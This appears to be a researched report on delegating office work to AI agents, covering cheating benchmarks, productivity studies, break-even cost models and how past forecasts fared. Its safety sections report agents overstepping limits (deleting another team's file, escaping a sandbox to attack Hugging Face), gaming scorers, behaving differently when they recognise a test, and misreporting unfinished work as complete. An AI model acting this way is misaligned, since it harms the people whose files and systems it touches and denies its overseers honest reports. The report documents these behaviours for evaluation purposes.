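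Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures a related problem, which is how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An assistant tidying a shared office folder could easily do the same.

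| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

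If these rates held for an owner who delegates 20 jobs a month, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 15% chance of cheating at least once each month, and Fable 5.2 a 57% chance. The real figures are probably lower, since many office jobs have no tempting shortcut. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough that it should affect which model a business chooses.

A model that resists attackers well may still cheat. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in the tracker's prompt injection test but cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A buyer therefore needs the results for both prompt injection and cheating.

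#### Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2

A low rate of misbehavior in a test is less reassuring if the model acts differently when it recognizes it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this in automated behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2. The results also matter to office users because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

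In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were 36% and 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, a user can't tell how well the audits predict what the model would do in an ordinary mailbox.

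#### Government tests and incident records

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also measured how often AI models cheat in simulated hacking tasks. It counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor reviewed the records and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its rates as minimums. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation in August.

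In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July left their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Hacking tasks reward this sort of behavior, so they probably overstate the risk in office work. But a business that gives an assistant a password for one purpose still has to consider that the assistant might use it for another.

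### Unfinished work reported as done

False reports from the assistant are more likely than sandbox escapes to affect the quarterly invoices. The assistant might save 28 of 31 attachments, fail on the rest and write that all the invoices are in the folder. Most of the premature endings in OSWorld 2.0 were probably mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, but a false report would give the accountant the wrong total whether or not it was deliberate.

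Newer models are more truthful about their own work, at least in programming. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized its code dishonestly in 65.2% of cases in one test, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, owners may check less carefully as false reports become rarer.

Asking the assistant whether it finished can uncover an unintentional omission, but is much less useful against deception, since few of the models in the British tests admitted to cheating. Records of what the assistant did are more dependable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped and deceived. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have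 caught every one.

Few small businesses will read logs, but the automatic file count suggested earlier would expose this kind of false report. It should run outside the assistant's control, so the owner sees "28 of 31 saved" before approving an email that describes the set as complete.

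## When delegation with review saves time and money

Even a safe assistant is of little use if the owner spends longer instructing and checking it than the job would take by hand. Let *H* be the time the owner would need to do the task alone, *I* the time to give instructions, *R* the time to review the result, and *p* the chance that the assistant succeeds. If the owner has to redo every failed task from scratch, then on average

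*time saved = H − I − R − (1 − p)H = pH − I − R*

Delegation therefore pays when

*p > (I + R) / H*

For a 60-minute task with 5 minutes of instruction and 10 of review, the break-even success rate is 15/60, or 25%. For a 5-minute task with 1 minute of instruction and 2 of review, it is 3/5, or 60%.

| Success rate | Saved on the 60-minute task | Saved on the 5-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3 minutes | −2 minutes |
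| 50% | 15 minutes | −30 seconds |
| 75% | 30 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 90% | 39 minutes | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| 100% | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |

The leading models of spring 2026 completed about 19% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person 45 to 90 minutes. At that rate, delegating with review would have taken this owner longer than doing the tasks alone. If Claude Fable 5.2 completes between half and two thirds of them, as estimated earlier, it would save 15 to 25 minutes per task.

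Short tasks need a higher success rate to break even, and *OSWorld 2.0* found that they aren't reliably easier for an assistant. Owners can lower the break-even rate by grouping small tasks. Twenty 5-minute tasks delegated together, with 5 minutes of instruction and 20 of review, have a break-even rate of 25%. Reusing an instruction also lowers the rate. If the owner of the invoices spends 1 minute updating last quarter's request instead of 5 writing a new one, it falls from 25% to 18%.

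Many failed drafts are mostly right, so it is also harsh to assume that the owner must redo the whole task. Delegating the 60-minute task saves 25 minutes even when every draft needs repair, provided the owner finds the mistakes and can repair each draft in 20 minutes.

### What a missed error costs

Reviewers miss some failures. Let *d* be the catch rate and *L* the time somebody later spends dealing with a missed error. The account becomes

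*time saved = H − I − R − (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]*

Suppose the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, the owner catches 60% of its failures, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. On the 60-minute task, the owner appears to save an average of 41 minutes. This is more than the 39 minutes in the table because an owner who misses a failure doesn't spend an hour redoing the work. But fixing missed errors later takes an average of 24 minutes per task, so the real saving is 17 minutes.

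Delegating the 5-minute task appears to save 1.7 minutes but actually loses 22 minutes. A single mistake that wastes ten hours cancels the apparent savings from about 350 such tasks.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the break-even defect cost, which is the loss per error at which a tool stops being worthwhile. It equals the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error wastes less than 600 minutes. Owners can compare this figure with their own likely loss from an error, which differs a lot between a misnamed folder and a mistake in a tax return.

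Lijo applies a break-even calculation to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 did well. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if the harm from each additional wrong answer was equivalent to less than about 47 minutes of work, and most wrong recommendations to a client do more harm than that.

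Errors get expensive quickly once they are sent to someone else. In an example from *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long repetitive tasks, GPT-5.4 had to complete an insurance form with five supporting files, but it attached only two and emailed the form. A user who noticed the missing files in a draft could add them in a minute, but an insurer that received the incomplete form might reject the claim.

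#### How much review is worth doing

Review time isn't fixed, since a sensible owner checks an unreliable assistant for longer. Lijo models review as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially with time. If finding an error takes *m* minutes on average and fixing it takes *F*, the best review time is

*R = m × ln(q / q₀)*, where *q₀ = m / (L − F)*

Here *q* is the share of drafts with an error, and *q₀* is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. The table uses Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 for one that gets through.

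| Drafts with an error | Best review time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better assistant saves the owner time but doesn't reduce the errors that go out until its work no longer needs checking. Making the work easier to check improves quality sooner. The model's reviewers are much better than real ones, though. They would catch 92% of errors in twelve minutes, whereas people in the experiments described earlier caught between 14% and 76%.

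Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that trusted the assistant too much. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained a wrong figure, but 30% did, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work. The test involved only 40 drafts and no people, but an owner who has seen a few good results in a row could easily make the same mistake.

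### GDPval's calculation with review included

The OpenAI paper that introduced GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) analyzes professional work in much the same way. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is about 90 times as fast as the expert if review time is ignored.

The paper then assumes that the expert tries the model once, reviews the draft, and does the whole task by hand unless the draft beats a professional's. GPT-5's drafts did so 39% of the time, which gives an average of

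*4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes*

Once review is counted, the speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, or to 1.39 times if the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough. With GPT-5's drafting time, 28% of drafts must be good enough for delegation to break even. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work slower, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, just about broke even.

These figures probably understate the benefit. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human versions, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's draft. Lijo calculates that the speed-up from trying the model once could range from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. Even if a model drafted perfectly and instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed 3.7 times unless review became faster.

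Newer models do better within that limit. If the expert accepted the 70.9% of GPT-5.2's drafts that matched or beat the professional's, and the other times in the calculation stayed the same, the speed-up would be about 1.75 times.

The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is at most about 2% of all its drafts. An owner who missed such an error could lose far more than the time saved.

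### Savings measured at work

The best evidence from offices comes from a randomized experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months and gave half of them access. According to software logs, workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group. For those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. They answered about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings didn't change, and the estimated effect on documents was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

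This is a large saving on the kind of work the forecast covers, but the Copilot of 2023 and 2024 summarized and drafted messages rather than carrying out whole tasks. The logs also don't measure the quality of the emails.

Other estimates vary with the method. In a British trial from September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day with Copilot (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). A Danish study that matched survey answers to records of hours and pay found that people who used AI at work saved only 3% of their time (Fortune, 2025). That is about an hour in a 37-hour week, or half of what the civil servants reported.

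Self-reported time savings may be unreliable. In METR's experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, and Lijo notes that they misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. His re-analysis gives a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that selection could have distorted the result.

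The British Department for Business and Trade ran a three-month Copilot pilot with 1,000 licenses. About 70% of participants were volunteers, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Most users saved some time, especially on writing, but other tasks took longer, and the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity (Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025)). People made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correction, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Any time spent on those corrections reduces the saving.

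In a controlled experiment described in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker, but quality was again mixed, with better text and worse images.

#### The 87% estimate for an assistant that acts

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings from Perplexity Computer, an assistant that carries out whole tasks. The researchers matched 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person gave nearly the same request to Computer and to Perplexity's search product. They estimate that Computer reduced the time per task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36.

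Both numbers rely on assumed rather than measured human working times. The researchers calculated the 269 minutes by assigning a human time to each action the assistant took, such as 15 minutes for writing a new file and 5 for running a command. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of machine time and an assumed 10 minutes for instruction and review, whether the work was right or wrong. A second estimate, made by a language model, gave similar savings but also relied on guessed human times. PPC Land points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity.

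The result doesn't depend much on the 10 minutes allowed for oversight, since Computer would still be faster on average if oversight took 20 times as long. The larger uncertainty is whether people would have done the work the way the assistant did, and how much of the assistant's work was correct. In the study's cost comparison, which fits the break-even rule well, a person who could do the manual steps in under about 20 minutes would do the task as cheaply alone.

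Programmers who use agents every day describe losing time in ways that a fixed 10 minutes would miss. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, 49% of the 67 substantive answers about what lost them time mentioned wrong or low-quality output. Another 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned time spent checking, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. Controlled evidence on office agents is only starting to appear. A Harvard Business School team registered one trial at a large company, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, for February 2026.

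### Running costs and waiting time

A model's price per attempt can understate the cost of a completed task, because the owner also pays for failed attempts. The next table divides the estimated costs on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard by the full-completion scores.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Full-completion score | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $35.80 | 13.9% | $258 |
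| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | $14.40 | 9.3% | $155 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

A person paid $60 an hour would do the median task for about $96. MiniMax M3 is cheaper before counting review, but its user would have to review about 22 attempts for each completed task. At 10 minutes each, the reviews alone would cost more than doing the task by hand. Snorkel AI lists no costs for newer models. Their higher completion rates should reduce the cost per completed task unless each attempt costs much more.

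Models charge little for short tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 workplace tasks at about 36 cents each. It caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. These can cost more than the model itself. If each one takes an hour to deal with, at $60 an hour, side effects add an average of $1.14 per task, about three times what the model charges.

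Most office users pay a subscription instead. Perplexity charged $20 or $200 a month for its paid plans in 2025. An owner whose time is worth $60 an hour has to save 20 minutes a month to justify the $20 plan and 3 hours 20 minutes to justify the $200 plan. If the assistant saves 39 minutes on our quarterly invoice task, it saves an average of 13 minutes a month, so the owner would need to use it for other work as well to justify either plan.

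An agent's slowness matters less than it seems if the owner can do something else while it works. Delay was a serious problem in 2025. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that an agent needed 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. In March 2026, *OSExpert* (2026) found that agents still took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on its tasks.

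The latest assistants are often faster than a person on long jobs. GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, less than half the median human time. In actual use, Perplexity Computer sessions ran for a median of 9 minutes and a mean of 26.

Speed alone isn't a good reason to choose an assistant. In *CAP* (2026), a test of tasks that span several websites, people took 16.3 minutes on average. Genspark and Dia took under two minutes but completed the smallest shares of the work. Taking longer didn't guarantee good results either, since an agent running GPT-5 took 15.3 minutes and scored only 15% on the partial-completion measure.

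Approval can add to the wait, since about 24% of Perplexity Computer sessions paused to ask for it.

### How many people delegate, and what

Use of assistants that carry out tasks is growing fast from a small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's data on its Codex agent and found that the number of weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over a 28-day period, fewer than 1% of active users with personal OpenAI accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. These shares somewhat understate delegation because they exclude people who use the agent features inside ChatGPT.

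Independent surveys mostly cover chatbot use. In one cited by Dillon and colleagues, 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many let an assistant act for them.

Research and documents are more common requests than email. In a sample of 100,000 requests to Perplexity Computer, 25.8% were for research and analysis and 18.6% were for documents and similar material. Only 7.9% of the matched sessions used a connector to an outside service, so few of them could have been tasks like the one in the forecast, which goes from email to a spreadsheet and back to email, unless the assistant reached the mailbox through a browser.

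An earlier study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), covers requests made from July to October 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, including 8% for editing documents. Email management wasn't among the categories above 5%. About 55% of requests were personal and 30% professional. The earliest users made nine times as many requests per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone, so figures from early adopters exaggerate how much ordinary users will use the assistant.

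Copilot has the clearest data on how often people return. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, 55% of workers with access used it in the first week, weekly use settled at about 37%, and one in ten never tried it. Comet users tended to stay with the same kind of task in the short term, then moved gradually from travel and media toward productivity, learning and careers.

### Why use and reliability don't move together

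How much people use an assistant depends more on their employer than on their type of work. Average weekly use of Copilot ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another, although all the firms had volunteered for the experiment. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while previous habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed because of their training and management. The employer matters even more for an assistant that takes actions, because someone has to grant it access to mail and files and decide who reviews its work. At OpenAI, where employees have unlimited access to Codex and share their methods, nearly everyone uses it.

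Inexperience holds people back as well. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people new to agents were often unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to give them and what their own role was while the agent worked. Liability may also deter people. An accountant is usually still answerable for a wrong return when software did the arithmetic, and so may reasonably refuse a tool that saves ten minutes but is wrong 5% of the time.

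People can also use an assistant more than its reliability justifies, because the person who saves time often isn't the one who has to deal with the mistakes. An employee might get a summary in minutes, and a colleague or client might find a wrong figure in it weeks later. People may also use the tool because they enjoy it. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. That is good evidence that Copilot made work more pleasant, but it doesn't show that the work improved.

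Millions of people were using Perplexity's Comet browser by October 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet's assistant took sensitive actions without an approval step, and that Perplexity had published no safety tests specific to the agent. In *CAP*, Comet later had the highest partial completion, at 48%, but fully completed only 6% of the tasks. The human baseline was just 10%, so the test is very hard or its grading very strict. Still, a user who gets half a task done quickly may be satisfied and keep delegating, even if almost every result needs more work.

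## What earlier forecasts said and how they fared

Forecasts of an office assistant are much older than the technology behind today's products. In 1987 Apple released *Knowledge Navigator*, a concept video in which a professor talks to an assistant on a folding computer. The assistant reads out messages and appointments, finds research papers and calls a colleague. Details in the video suggest that it is set around 2011. Apple launched Siri on the iPhone in October of that year, but it handled one short command at a time, such as setting a reminder or sending a dictated text.

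The CALO project (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) came closer to the present forecast. From 2003 to 2008, the American defense research agency DARPA paid hundreds of researchers to build software that would organize a manager's email, files and meetings and help prepare documents. They produced prototypes and much research, and the company that created Siri grew out of the project, but no general office assistant went on sale.

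In August 2015, Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that could buy gifts, book restaurants and arrange travel. Staff supervised M and carried out many of the tasks themselves because the software couldn't. Facebook offered M only to a small group of users in California and closed it in January 2018.

Software of that period could handle only the kinds of request it was programmed for. Language models have largely removed this obstacle, so the early failures are weak evidence against a forecast made today, though they are better evidence that a convincing demonstration can come many years before a product.

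### Gates, Altman, Karpathy and Ho

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted on 9 November 2023 that within five years people would tell their devices what they wanted instead of switching between apps. He also expected that every internet user would soon have access to an AI assistant much better than any available at the time. Taylor (2023) reported this under the headline *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, which is a stronger claim because many people who could have an assistant won't want one.

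Gates's five-year deadline is November 2028. His claim about availability is already close to true, although some assistants now on sale require a paid plan or are unavailable in some countries. Gates expected most agents to cost money, but thought competition would make them very cheap. The headline's stronger version is much further from coming true. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made that prediction himself in September 2023, also with a five-year deadline. He may still be right if an ordinary chatbot counts as a personal assistant.

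Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI released Operator the same month and ChatGPT agent in July. Programmers took up agents quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites annualized revenue of more than $500 million for Anthropic's coding agent by September. The first half of Altman's statement therefore holds for programming, but there is much less evidence for the second half. Even by October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Altman's statement is also hard to prove wrong because he wrote "may".

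Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the progress of the past 18 months and found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Allowing for similar delays is useful when judging announcements about next year's assistants, though Todd's review mostly covers what AI can do rather than how many people use it.

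Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious. In October 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He meant an agent that a company could employ like an intern, and thought it would take about ten years, until roughly 2035, to fix weaknesses such as poor computer use and the inability to keep learning on the job. Computer use has improved a lot since he said this, and Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that agents did about 80% of his coding, up from 20% two months earlier. But an intern who learns the job is a higher standard than an assistant whose work somebody reviews, so his forecast and the three-year forecast could both be right.

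#### Ho's three tasks at Epoch AI

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a forecast that is unusually easy to check. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), he gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and estimated when they would produce, on the first try, a result he would actually use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
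|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong figures and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

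The publishing task is the closest to ordinary office work. It takes Ho about two hours and requires little thought, but it involves several programs and many small steps. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT's browser agent copied it, then put made-up footnotes in the wrong places. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have published the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers, but the article was not published, and Ho stepped in.

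Ho based his date for this task partly on METR's time horizons. These are 40 to 100 times shorter for work on the screen than for software, but they grow at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. A five-hour horizon for software therefore corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes on the screen. After nearly five doublings, in mid-2028, the on-screen horizon would be about 1.4 to 3.5 hours, a range that includes Ho's two-hour task.

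This may be too slow. If Claude Fable 5.2 fully completes at least half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, as estimated earlier, assistants can already do a good deal of screen work that takes a person an hour and a half. But Epoch AI's standard is stricter than a benchmark checker's, and newer models still failed to meet it in tests by Hong and colleagues in October and by Hong in November.

The end of 2026 is only weeks away, but it will test Ho's forecasts much less than the dates in 2027 and 2028 will. If the three tasks are independent, Ho's odds imply a 77% chance that AI will still be unable to do any of them on 31 December.

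### *AI 2027* and its computer-use predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published 3 April 2025) tells a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following years. Most of it concerns superhuman AI, but it opens in mid-2025 with personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. These assistants ask the user to confirm purchases, are unreliable in practice and struggle to attract many users.

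In two footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. They expected assistants to score 65% in mid-2025, up from Operator's 38% at the time of the forecast, and the leading model released in early 2026 to score 80%.

| Prediction | Scores around the deadline | First known scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% by mid-2025 | 42.2% in late May (Claude Sonnet 4); about 61% in August (CoAct-1, a research system) | 69.9% on 3 October (Agent S3 with GPT-5) |
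| 80% by early 2026 | 75.0% in March (GPT-5.4) | 83.5% by the end of June (Claude Opus 4.8) |

OpenAI measured the March score in its own tests. A reader quoted it in a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario.

Both predictions got the direction right but expected the improvement too soon. How far off they were depends on which results count. Agent S3 reached 69.9% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing the best, which costs far more than one attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65% in November, scoring 66.3% in a single attempt. In October a small company, AGI, Inc., claimed 76.3%, but its entry later disappeared from the official leaderboard.

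Readers who checked the first prediction disagreed about how it fared. The forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* argued in mid-2025 that agents were behind. Another post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, argued that the predictions for August came true in September, making them weeks late rather than months. It relies on OSWorld-Verified, but the prediction was about the original version, which had broken tasks. The comparison may therefore slightly favor the forecasters.

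#### The authors' own grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. They estimated that, overall, measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At 50%, a change the scenario put one year away would take two. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to average within each category first, which gives the lower figure. This seems sensible, since computing power is only a means to better AI.

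A rough calculation for OSWorld gives a similar result. Reaching a score of 65% took six months from April 2025, if the best-of-ten result counts, instead of the predicted three to five. Reaching 80% took up to 15 months instead of ten to twelve. Progress on these short computer tasks was therefore between half and about four-fifths as fast as predicted. That is a good record for a scenario that many readers considered extreme.

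Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, including the unreliable agents and the slow uptake. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* gives a good reason to discount these grades. A public tracker had rated the scenario 100% accurate, but the items it marked correct were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario came out. The scenario's section on mid-2025 contained only two numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo mark the other one, on a coding benchmark, as a clear miss, because they predicted a score of 85% and the actual score was 74.5%.

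The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their median dates were somewhat later, according to a note added to the web version in November 2025. Treating 2027 as the year by which they considered AGI more likely than not would therefore misstate their forecast.

### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best OSWorld score at the end of the year. The best score at the time was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. The result was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Assistants had reached 60% by August.

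Most of the 421 people who took the survey had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They still expected slower progress in computer use than occurred. Those who expected fast progress seem to have had the better argument. They saw the tasks as engineering problems that more effort would solve, while others thought models would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI adds that few people probably knew at the time how much of OSWorld an assistant can do without using the screen.

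Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For OSWorld, 86% of the ranges contained it, so people were about as uncertain as they should have been. (Epoch AI revised the result upward from 66.3% after publication, and the 86% may be based on the older figure.) For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

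The same forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They were roughly right about a benchmark but less accurate about customer spending and public concern.

### Scores, products and everyday use

A single grade for a forecast about assistants hides this difference. The table separates what the forecasts claimed about benchmark scores, products and use.

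| Forecast | Benchmark scores | Products | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2023 | No claim | Nearly met, two years early | No claim; the headline's "everyone" is far off |
| Altman, January 2025 | No claim | Met | Met in programming; weak evidence for companies in general |
| *AI 2027*, for mid-2025 | One to five months late | Met | Correctly predicted that few people would use assistants |
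| AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | 12.6 points too low | No question | Revenue forecast too low by almost half |

Product launches have been the easiest part to predict, because a company can launch an assistant on time by calling it experimental, limiting it to a few countries or releasing it before it works well. Altman's own company launched the products that would count toward his forecast, so he had considerable control over that part of the result.

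Forecasts of use are harder to score because surveys and sales figures rarely separate delegating tasks to an assistant from chatting with it. Revenue is a particularly poor measure because it rises when a programmer pays for a coding agent or a student subscribes to a chatbot, even if neither lets an assistant handle their email.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has better evidence, from a representative survey of 1,106 employed American adults in July. One in five said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Analyzing data was the most common such task (7.1% of respondents), and maintaining records was third (5.3%). But for most of the ten tasks surveyed, fewer than 7% of the workers who did the task had AI do most or all of it.

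Workers in the survey used 66% of AI outputs with minor changes or none. Epoch AI found that it would accept none of the models' work as delivered, but its researchers tested whole tasks, while the workers mostly asked for help with part of a task and could choose where AI was useful. The survey also covers all kinds of AI, so a worker who pastes records into a chatbot counts the same as one whose assistant updates them directly. It shows that delegation to AI has become fairly common at work, but not whether many people let an assistant act on their accounts.

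### Forecasts that are still open

The best-known open forecasts concern AGI or something close to it rather than office assistants, and their dates range from the present to about 2050. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's most recent dates. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports the forecast that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made on 25 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the furthest dates, from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

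Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares the panel's definition of AGI with the forecast in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Mollick gives a definition and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets it.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mollick | AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost" reached in November 2026 |
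| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
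| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens |

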